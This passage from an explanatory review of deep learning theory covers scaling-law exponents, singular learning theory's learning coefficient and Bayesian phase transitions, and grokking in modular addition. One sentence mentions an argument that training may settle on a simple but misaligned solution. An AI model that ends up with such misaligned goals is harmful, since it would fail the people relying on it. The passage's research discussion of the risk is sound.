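Bahri and colleagues trace the exponent to the number of ways the data can vary. A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but realistic photographs occupy a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. If the manifold has dimension $d$, halving the distance between neighbouring training points takes $2^d$ times as many points, so the typical distance between $D$ training points falls as $D^{-1/d}$. For a network that interpolates between training points in nearly straight lines, the error grows as the square of this distance, and the squared error as its fourth power. The loss therefore falls as about $D^{-4/d}$, which gives an exponent of 0.2 for a 20-dimensional manifold.

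When the labels came from another network and the researchers chose the input dimension $d$, the measured exponents followed $4/d$. The relationship was less clear for standard image datasets. However, merging classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images affected it strongly. This fits a theory in which the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels.

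Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed instead in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those needed most often in the data. Suppose the $i$-th most common skill has frequency $i^{-b}$ and a model with $N$ weights has room for about $N$ skills. The loss is then the total frequency of the missing skills, about $N^{-(b-1)}$. This is the same sum as in the solvable case, with skills in place of eigenmodes. The prediction for data differs, because it takes about $i^b$ examples for the $i$-th skill to occur often enough to be learned. $D$ examples are therefore enough for $D^{1/b}$ skills, and the loss falls as $D^{-(b-1)/b}$. With $b=1.3$, the exponent is 0.3 for model size and 0.23 for data.

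In the skills picture, a model either has a skill or lacks it. Language models, however, seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*) studied superposition in a small model trained to compress many features into $m$ dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the overlap by changing the penalty on large weights.

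With little overlap, the model left out the rarer features, and the loss depended on their frequencies, as in the skills picture. With strong overlap, it represented every feature, but each interfered with the others. When many directions share an $m$-dimensional space, two of them typically have a squared overlap of about $1/m$, so the loss was proportional to $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies, although it fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven. In four families of language models with between 100 million and 70 billion weights, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width. If tokens are the features, leaving out the rare ones would give an exponent close to 0, because a token's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank.

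The small model has no transformer layers, so it cannot account for losses that arise in processing the features. Width can also limit how far the loss falls in a way that does depend on the data. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model that predicts each token from the previous one, using random embeddings of limited width. Its formula for the loss, which depends on the width, the vocabulary size and how quickly token frequencies fall with rank, closely matched experiments on two collections of English text.

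### Exponents from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made the first quantitative prediction of $\alpha_D$ for language models trained on real text. They assumed that more data helps mainly by letting a model use tokens from further back. The prediction requires two measurements.

The first measurement is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. For each distance $n$, a table records how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs $n$ apart than it would by chance. The table's largest singular value falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The second measurement is how much a longer context helps. The conditional entropy $H_n$ is the lowest possible average loss when predicting a token from the previous $n$ tokens, and the gap between $H_n$ and its limiting value shrinks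 as $n^{-\gamma}$. The exponent then follows in three steps.

1. In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise in the correlations has a size of about $P^{-1/2}$. A model can detect a correlation only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than this, so it can use tokens up to a distance of about $n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
2. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to $H_{n^*}$.
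3. Substituting $n^*$ into the power law for the entropy gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \;\propto\; P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on different amounts of text, making sure model size did not limit performance.

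| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted $\alpha_D=\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured $\alpha_D$, first eight points of the curve (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text lets a model use context about 3.7 times longer, which cuts the reducible part of the loss by about a third. The match depends somewhat on how much of the curve one fits. With 12 points instead of eight, the measured interval for TinyStories drops to 0.149–0.175.

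A more detailed test used a separate loss curve for each context length $n$, and these curves look quite different. The theory implies that dividing $P$ by $n^{2\beta}$ and multiplying the loss by $n^\gamma$ should make them coincide. They did on both datasets, with the partial exception of the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves coincided best with $\beta$ at about 0.65. Step 2 also held for short contexts, where losses approached their final values faster than the overall loss did.

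The measurement of $\gamma$ is the weakest part of the prediction. Nobody can count every possible context, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $H_n$ from the losses of trained models. The prediction therefore needs at least one well-trained model, although several architectures gave consistent values. For WikiText, the central estimate of $\gamma$ comes from only three points. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) warns that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so an apparent power law could be an effect of limited data. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares a theory of random grammars with entropies measured with language models. For Qwen and Llama models, the entropy initially appeared to decay faster than a power law.

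The experiments are also small. Even the largest training sets only let models use a few tens of tokens of context, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of over 100,000. Nobody seems to have directly retested the formula at larger scale yet. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that, in ten collections of text and speech from six language families, the benefit of having earlier words in their proper order rather than scrambled fell roughly as one over their distance. This supports the idea that language has power-law structure over long distances, but it doesn't test the formula.

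### Does the data set the exponent at all?

Liu and Gore argue that for large language models it does not. In their view, the data affects only the constants in a scaling law, and general properties of the network fix the exponents:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

where $\tau$ is training time weighted by the learning rate, $m$ is width and $\ell$ is the number of layers. The width term comes from superposition, and the depth term from layers that each reduce the error a little, like repeated noisy measurements. The time term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the predictions become confident, its gradients shrink in a way that gives an exponent of one third for almost any data. Since $N$ is about $12m^2\ell$, the best choice of width and depth also gives a model-size exponent of one third.

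The formula fits three families of language models well. When Liu and Gore left the time exponent free for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. They accept that Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents describe early training, when predictions are still uncertain, but say that the steeper law applies later. Other researchers have found power laws in models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data has no explicit power-law structure.

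However, the measured intervals for TinyStories and WikiText in the table above don't overlap, so in small models the exponent seems to depend on the data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that it can also depend on data preprocessing and on whether the network learns features. The two theories may partly describe different things, since Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of text and tuned training separately for each amount, whereas Liu and Gore treat data as a stand-in for the number of training steps. One could distinguish the theories by training much larger models on two collections of text with clearly different values of $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and checking whether the exponents still differ.

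Proofs are unlikely to settle this soon. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), the rigorous theory of scaling laws extends to shallow networks that learn features, but not yet to transformers or attention.

### A theory of data

Where the data does matter, each explanation starts from numbers that describe the data, such as the dimension of a manifold, the frequencies of skills, or $\beta$ and $\gamma$. A theory of data would explain why these numbers have the values they do. Simon and colleagues suggest that networks may often learn from a small set of statistics, and ask which statistics these are.

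Hierarchical models, which generate artificial text from a grammar, are a promising example. A starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on down to words. Suppose there are five rounds of expansion, with eight possible symbols in each round and four ways to expand each symbol. A single starting symbol can then produce $4^{31}$, or about $5\times10^{18}$, different strings of 32 words, yet the grammar has only 160 rules. Memorising the strings is infeasible, but a network that finds the rules could learn from far fewer examples.

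A network can infer the rules from correlations. If two pairs of words are alternative expansions of the same symbol, they are interchangeable and have the same correlations with the words around them. The network can learn to treat both pairs as the same unit, then use correlations between units to learn the next level of the hierarchy, and so on. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that correlations between short strings and later tokens can be enough to recover the whole structure.

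The hierarchy also explains why correlations would follow a power law. When the distance between two words doubles, the symbol that produced both is typically one level higher. If each extra level multiplies the correlation by about 0.54, the correlation falls with distance $n$ as $n^{-0.88}$, the same exponent as in TinyStories.

A complete description of the data would not be enough to predict the exponent for every learner. Kernel methods and shallow networks cannot learn even simple grammars of this kind. On some hierarchical data, convolutional networks do better than transformers because they apply the same weights at every position.

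### From average loss to particular behaviour

The formula $\gamma/(2\beta)$ gives only the exponent, so predicting the loss of a particular model also requires fitting the constants $B$ and $L_0$. The loss is also an average over all tokens. Suppose a capability matters for one token in ten million, and acquiring it raises the probability the model gives to the correct token in those cases from 1/150 to nearly 1. This lowers the loss on each of those tokens by about 5 but lowers the average by only 0.0000005, which is far too small to see on a scaling curve.

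The skills picture links each point on the curve to the rarest skill learned so far, but to predict with it, one would need a list of skills and their frequencies before training. Frequencies alone may not be enough, because targets with a higher leap complexity take more examples to learn. Liu and colleagues also suggest that two models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in how well they reason.

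A scaling law also does not distinguish between solutions that perform equally well on the test data, such as detecting cows and detecting grass in the earlier example.

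## Singular learning theory and the choice between simple and accurate solutions

Two solutions can have nearly the same loss even though one takes up far more of the space of possible weights. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, uses this difference to predict where a Bayesian posterior will concentrate. The posterior favours simple solutions when there is little data, even if they are somewhat inaccurate, and switches to accurate ones as the data grows, often abruptly.

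### Why the usual approximation fails

Textbook statistics treats the loss near the best weights as a bowl. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works through this case. With $n$ training examples, the posterior is close to a Gaussian with a width of about $1/\sqrt n$ in every direction. If the model has $d$ weights, this region contains about $n^{-d/2}$ of the prior. The negative logarithm of that fraction is $\tfrac d2\log n$, so each weight adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$, whether or not it improves the fit.

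Many weight settings of a neural network compute the same function, so the bowl picture doesn't fit. For example, a network with two weights, $f(x)=abx$, computes the correct function $f(x)=x$ whenever $ab=1$. These best weights form a curve, and the posterior stays spread along it however much data arrives. Larger networks have many more such redundancies. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. Statisticians call a model singular if it has such redundancies, and regular if each function has one weight setting with a proper bowl around it.

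Watanabe replaced the count of weights with a measure of volume. Around a solution $w^*$, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\big)^{m-1}$$

Here $c$ is a constant and the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number, often 1. The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the allowed loss falls. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined it for the neighbourhood of a single solution. The table compares three models with two weights each.

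| Excess loss near the solution | $\lambda$ | Volume left when $\varepsilon$ shrinks 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ (a bowl) | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| $(ab-1)^2$ (a curved valley) | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ (two crossing valleys) | 1/4 | 1/10 |

When the loss around a solution is shaped like a bowl in $d$ dimensions, $\lambda=d/2$. Redundancy among the weights can only lower $\lambda$. A solution with a low $\lambda$ still works when its weights are imprecise. The number of weights that must be set correctly is roughly $2\lambda$.

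### The price of accuracy

To compare two solutions, draw a region $U$ around each and add up the posterior weight inside it:

$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Here $\varphi$ is the prior and $\ell_n(w)$ is the average loss over the $n$ training examples. The probability of a region is proportional to its $Z_n$. Physicists call $-\log Z_n$ the free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Watanabe proved that for large $n$

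$$-\log Z_n(U)\;\approx\; n\ell+\lambda\log n$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of the best weights in the region and $\lambda$ is their learning coefficient. A rough argument shows where this comes from. The factor $e^{-n\ell_n(w)}$ is close to its maximum, $e^{-n\ell}$, only where the excess loss is below about $1/n$. The volume of those weights is $V(1/n)$, or about $n^{-\lambda}$. The integral is therefore about $e^{-n\ell}\,n^{-\lambda}$, and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula. The full expansion also contains a term in $\log\log n$ and a constant that depends on the prior.

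Suppose that a simple solution has an excess loss of 0.01 and $\lambda=10$, and an exact solution has no excess loss and $\lambda=50$.

| Examples $n$ | Simple: $0.01n+10\log n$ | Exact: $50\log n$ | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 345 | simple |
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 | simple |
| 40,000 | 506 | 530 | simple |
| 45,000 | 557 | 536 | exact |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 | exact |

The two are equal when $n/\log n = 40/0.01 = 4{,}000$, at about 42,600 examples. The switch is sudden because these numbers are logarithms of probabilities. Over about 1,500 examples, the odds go from a thousand to one for the simple solution to a thousand to one against it, so researchers call this a Bayesian phase transition. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that training may settle on a simple but misaligned solution (discussed in a later section).

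Watanabe also showed that if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the expected test error of Bayesian prediction is about $\lambda/n$. With $\lambda=50$, reaching an error of 0.005 takes about 10,000 examples, even if the network has a million weights. A regular model with a million weights has $\lambda=500{,}000$ and would need about 100 million.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

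Calculating $\lambda$ exactly takes difficult algebraic geometry, and mathematicians have done it for only a few kinds of model, including deep linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value, but only for polynomials in two variables.

For real networks, Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the trained weights $w^*$ and measuring how much the loss rises:

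$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\text{average loss of the disturbed weights}-\ell_n(w^*)\Big)$$

The disturbed weights come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added Gaussian noise. An extra term pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ to keep them nearby. The estimate divides by $\log n$ because the method deliberately weakens the influence of the loss, which lets the sampler move further. If the loss is bowl-shaped around $w^*$, each direction then raises the average loss by $\log n/(2n)$, so $d$ directions give the correct value, $\hat\lambda=d/2$, while flat directions add nothing. With 50,000 examples, an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of 46.

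These estimates closely matched the known values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues then trained a residual network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower $\hat\lambda$ and higher test accuracy, even among runs that had reached zero training loss. No one knows the true $\lambda$ of a ResNet, so the experiment supports using $\hat\lambda$ to compare similar networks but doesn't show that its values are accurate. Hoogland and colleagues used changes in $\hat\lambda$ to find the stages of language model training described in an earlier section.

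SGLD is not guaranteed to converge in this setting, so its estimates of $\lambda$ call for caution. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the estimates were numerically stable only after tuning. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for such samplers, notes that deep linear networks are just one kind of singular model and that theory has yet to explain the samplers' success. One of the experiments below even produced negative estimates at very flat solutions, though the true $\lambda$ is always positive. The ranking of those estimates was still correct.

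### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the free energy formula on a network small enough for them to calculate $\lambda$ by hand. It compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

Only one input is active at a time. Each input has its own column of $W$, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. In the good solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

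| Solution | Loss | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Here, each value of $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in weight space that change the output. The network has 18 weights. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the output, which leaves 17 directions and gives a $\lambda$ of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the output, which removes three more directions.

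The formula predicts the switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets at each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. The prediction agrees well with this result, but it includes an estimate of the constant term, which matters because the hexagon needs larger weights and the prior makes those less probable. Without this term, the formula would give about 445.

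They then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started close to a four-sided arrangement, which made transitions easier to observe, and others started from samples of the posterior at $n=100$. The loss fell in steps, levelling off at the values of the known polygon solutions, and $\hat\lambda$ stepped up whenever the loss dropped.

From this, Chen and colleagues proposed that every transition during training has a counterpart in the posterior. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they saw, but were inconclusive for two, whose counterparts would occur at such small $n$ that the formula is unreliable. A transition in the posterior need not have a counterpart in training. The posterior at 1,000 examples favours the hexagon, but they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon in their SGD runs. The posterior's change from pentagon to hexagon was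 the only transition for which they had confirmed the predicted sample size.

### A general solution that gives way to memorisation

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reasoning to a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ has eight coordinates and $y=t\cdot x$ plus noise. The vector $t$, called the task, is the same throughout a sequence, and the transformer must predict each $y$ from the earlier pairs. The tasks come from a fixed list of $M$ vectors, and Carroll and colleagues varied $M$ from 1 to 32,768.

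A transformer can solve this problem in two ways. It can memorise the list and work out which of the $M$ tasks best fits the pairs so far, or it can estimate $t$ from the pairs by ridge regression, which also works for tasks that aren't on the list. The memorising solution has lower loss on training sequences. As $M$ grows, this advantage shrinks, and the solution's complexity should rise because there is more to store. The free energy formula therefore suggests three cases, if we treat training time as $n$.

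- If $M$ is small, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so the network should go straight to it.
- If $M$ is intermediate, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate. The network should learn it first and abandon it later.
- If $M$ is large, memorising is much more complex and barely more accurate, so the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

All three happened. With $M$ between 16 and 128, the loss on unlisted tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialised. With $M$ of 362 or more, the network reached ridge regression and stayed there. The measured $\hat\lambda$ of the memorising networks rose with $M$ and overtook that of ridge regression at about the value of $M$ where the fall and rise in loss first appeared.

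For intermediate $M$, further training made the network better at the tasks on its list and worse at all others. A theory that could predict when this happens would predict out-of-distribution behaviour, but so far the prediction is only qualitative. Carroll and colleagues measured $\hat\lambda$ in networks that had finished training, and they did not calculate the step at which a network would switch.

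Two details also fit poorly. The $\hat\lambda$ of the memorising networks stopped rising once $M$ exceeded 32, perhaps because these networks memorised the list only approximately. Also, according to the formula, networks should eventually memorise any finite list, since even a tiny difference in loss outweighs $\lambda\log n$ once $n$ is large enough. But networks with long lists never switched from ridge regression to memorisation. They may have needed more training or more capacity, or SGD may differ from the posterior here.

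### Does a low λ explain generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, because nothing in it connects a low $\lambda$ to a sensible function. Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that produces polynomials of degree up to four, in which some coefficients are products of several parameters. Skalse claimed that a needlessly complicated polynomial has the lowest $\lambda$. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of both experiments above, was not sure this is true of that model, but agreed that models with the problem exist.

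A model with one weight is enough to show it:

$$f(x)=(1+u^3)\,x^4$$

At $u=0$ the function is $x^4$, and changing $u$ by 0.1 changes the coefficient by only 0.001. At $u=-1$ the function is zero everywhere, and the same change in $u$ changes the coefficient by about 0.3. The excess loss near $x^4$ is proportional to $u^6$, so $\lambda=1/6$ there, compared with $\lambda=1/2$ for the zero function. The theory applies to this model, and the smaller $\lambda$ correctly indicates that $x^4$ needs less precision in $u$, but few people would call $x^4$ the simpler function.

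Skalse concluded that generalisation depends on the prior and on which functions the weights produce, and that singular learning theory leaves out both. On this view, the better explanation is that random weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, as the work on an inbuilt Occam's razor suggests. Skalse also pointed out that classical theory already guarantees good generalisation with unlimited data, so results about large $n$ don't explain why networks generalise from limited data.

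Murfet largely accepted the first point and separated two questions. The first is how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, because the penalty depends on $\lambda$ rather than on the number of weights. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. The theory reduces this to the question of why they have low $\lambda$ on such data (along with a low loss and a low value of a second geometric quantity), but doesn't answer it. Both researchers expect $\lambda$ to correlate with simplicity in real networks, which is plausible but still needs its own explanation.

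### Do the leading terms dominate?

Kaarel Hänni raised a different objection in the 2026 discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The free energy formula is an expansion for large $n$, but an overparameterised network has few examples per weight. Hänni guessed that networks usually begin to generalise correctly before $n$ is large enough for $n\ell$ and $\lambda\log n$ to outweigh the terms the formula leaves out, and was most confident of this for infinitely wide networks.

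In the earlier example, where the switch comes at 42,600 examples, the $\log n$ terms of the two solutions differ by $40\log n$, or about 430. Suppose the network has a million weights and the constant term differs by 0.001 per weight in favour of the simple solution. This adds 1,000 to the difference and moves the switch to about 148,000 examples.

Hänni also considered the cruder posterior from the first section, which keeps only the weight settings that fit the training labels to within a fixed distance. A solution that fits is then normally surrounded by others that fit equally well, so $\ell$ and $\lambda$ are both zero. The leading terms don't distinguish such solutions, and only their total volumes matter.

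Murfet replied that the theory isn't restricted to enormous datasets. Physicists and statisticians routinely use expansions of this kind at finite sizes, and in Murfet's view only experiments can show when they work. Hänni thought one could also estimate the neglected terms, or calculate them exactly in simple cases.

The polygon experiment partly supports both sides. The formula worked at about 600 examples, far from the infinite-data limit, but the constant term changed the prediction by a third. The experiment also used more than 30 examples for every weight, so it provides little evidence about the overparameterised networks that Hänni had in mind. Testing the formula in that setting would require a network with more weights than examples and two known solutions, along with independent values of $\lambda$ and the constant terms.

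### From the posterior to gradient descent

The free energy formula describes the posterior, and noise in training connects the posterior to SGD. SGLD adds random noise to each step, and with small enough steps and a long enough run, it visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. SGD also has noise, because it uses random batches. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists conditions under which SGD samples from a "tempered" posterior, which multiplies the loss by a constant factor set by the learning rate and batch size. The steps must be small, each batch must be a small part of the dataset, and the noise must vary slowly across the space of weights.

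In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) modelled the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are hard to reach. They concluded that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for which regions are accessible. Their experiments on several models and datasets supported this.

The hexagon may be missing because it is hard for training to reach. A sampler with any noise will eventually cross every barrier in the loss, though this might take impractically long. Gradient flow has no noise and stays in the first minimum it reaches. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the results can depend on whether the training time goes to infinity before or after the noise goes to zero.

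Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives the strongest recent evidence that training noise itself favours a low $\lambda$. Larsson studied noisy gradient descent with a very small learning rate, starting from weights that already have zero loss. The third loss in the first table, $w_1^2w_2^4$, which is zero along both axes, shows the mechanism. Suppose the weights start on the $w_2$ axis, where $\lambda=1/2$.

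1. Noise keeps pushing the weights off the axis, and the gradient pushes them back.
2. The valley around the axis is wider where $w_2$ is smaller. At half the distance from the origin, it is four times as wide.
3. The slopes of the valley therefore push the weights, on average, towards the wide end. The average push is proportional to $1/w_2$, so it becomes stronger as the weights approach the origin.
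4. There they meet the $w_1$ axis, where $\lambda=1/4$. They continue along this axis and never return to the first.

Larsson's theorem suggests that the same happens for a very general class of losses. The weights drift along the set of perfect solutions towards lower $\lambda$, as far as they can without leaving it. This fits Lau and colleagues' finding that higher learning rates and smaller batches, which both make SGD noisier, lower $\hat\lambda$.

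The theorem doesn't yet establish this for real training. Larsson identified the limiting motion within each part of the zero-loss set but did not prove that the noisy process converges to it. The theorem requires noise that is equally strong in all directions, unlike that of SGD, and a loss that is analytic (equal to its power series near every point), which excludes ReLU networks. It concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's formula relates $\lambda$ to the loss over the whole data distribution. A month later, Levine still called it a central open question whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

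For now, researchers work around the gap by treating the neighbourhood of the weights at some point in training as a small Bayesian model of its own, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes. This shows how precisely the weights must be set for the current solution, but not whether training will leave it. One commenter on Skalse's essay thought many people underestimate the difference between SGD and posterior sampling, citing networks trained on modular addition, which sometimes memorise their training data even though a general solution is available.

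## One task under several theories: modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $P$. With $P=12$ it is clock arithmetic, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The whole task is a table of $P^2$ sums, which is small enough to analyse with several of the theories above. Researchers also know in detail how one trained network solves it.

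### Memorising first, generalising later

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo $P=113$, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The loss was cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the right answer), and the optimiser was AdamW with strong weight decay.

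Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy, measured on the other pairs, stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the data, test accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking.

The transformer had learned to add numbers by adding angles. Here is the method for $3+4$ with $P=5$.

1. Place the numbers around a circle, 72° apart. The number 3 is at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59. The number 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95.
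2. Combine them with the identities for the sum of two angles:
$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B = (-0.81)(0.31)-(-0.59)(-0.95)=-0.81$$
$$\sin(A+B)=\sin A\cos B+\cos A\sin B = (-0.59)(0.31)+(-0.81)(-0.95)=0.59$$
These are the cosine and sine of 144°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from 144°. The answers 0 to 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so 2 wins. This is correct, since 7 leaves remainder 2.

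With $P=113$, the numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the answers next to the right one score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The transformer widened this gap by running the method at five frequencies ($k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. At frequency $k$, each number is $k$ times as far round the circle. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

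There is strong evidence that the network works this way. For 433 of its 512 hidden neurons, a single frequency accounts for most of each neuron's activity. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues then went back through training to see when the network began using these frequencies. It memorised the training data for about 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the trigonometric circuit, with no visible change in test accuracy. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. But tracking these frequencies requires knowing which ones the network ends up using, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

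### Why fixed features only memorise

The kernel theory explains the first part of this. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive the eigenmodes of the Gaussian process kernel for an infinitely wide two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs. When $P$ is prime, the kernel has only three distinct eigenvalues, and the target lies entirely in the span of $(P-1)^2$ modes that share one of them.

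With $P=113$ there are 12,544 of these modes and 3,831 training pairs, so the sum rule limits each mode's learnability to at most 0.31. The error formula then gives about 70% of the error of a model that has learned nothing. Pure memorisation would give roughly the same result, because it would remove the error on the 30% of pairs in the training set and leave the error on the rest unchanged.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version. The numbers enter as unrelated symbols and the starting weights are random, so renaming the numbers makes no difference to training. In the fixed-kernel regime, the real addition table is therefore exactly as hard to learn as any version scrambled by renaming. No kernel can do well on all these versions, and the paper shows that a kernel needs at least a constant fraction of the whole table as training data to get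 its squared error below half that of always answering zero. It also proves that a moderately wide network can fit its training pairs perfectly in this regime. The limit on kernels applies to squared error, and nobody has yet proved the same for the share of wrong answers.

A network needs far fewer pairs once its features can change. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a two-layer network generalises from about $P^{5/3}$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors, if it separates the right answers from the wrong ones by a wide margin relative to its largest weight. The share of the table it needs therefore falls as $P^{-1/3}$, halving when $P$ grows eightfold. Their experiments with cross-entropy loss supported this exponent. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find such a network, but in their experiments it did, with a tiny penalty on the largest weight.

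### A late switch from fixed to changing features

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the delay is the time a network takes to leave the fixed-kernel regime. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, which suit the task badly, and later changes them. The delay occurs only if there is enough data for a feature-learning network to generalise but not enough for a kernel to do so.

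They worked out the theory for a different task, a quadratic function of one direction in a $D$-dimensional input. A kernel needs about $D^2$ examples to learn it and a feature-learning network about $D$, so grokking is possible when the number of examples is between the two. They then ran experiments on modular addition. A two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons and $P=23$ grokked when trained on 90% of the pairs, with squared loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Multiplying its output by a larger constant, which Chizat and colleagues had shown makes training lazier, lengthened the delay. Changing this constant had the same effect on the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used, and with a small enough constant the delay disappeared.

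This is good evidence about the cause, because the output scale changes the regime without changing the architecture or the data. Mohamadi and colleagues measured the switch between regimes more directly. In their two-layer networks, the tangent kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. But Kumar and colleagues don't derive how much data or training time the switch takes.

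Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had offered an explanation based on the size of the weights. They found that solutions that generalise tend to have weights of a certain overall size $w_c$, while many larger weight settings fit the training data without generalising. A network that starts with large weights, of size $w_0$, soon fits its training data and then waits for weight decay to shrink them. If weight decay has strength $\gamma$, the delay is about

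$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

so halving the weight decay doubles the delay. They tested this on a small network learning from a teacher network, with starting weights twice the usual size. The time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to $\gamma$, as predicted, and the time to fit the training data did not depend on it. They could also produce grokking on MNIST by enlarging the starting weights and using only 1,000 images. On arithmetic data, holding the weights at a small size almost eliminated it.

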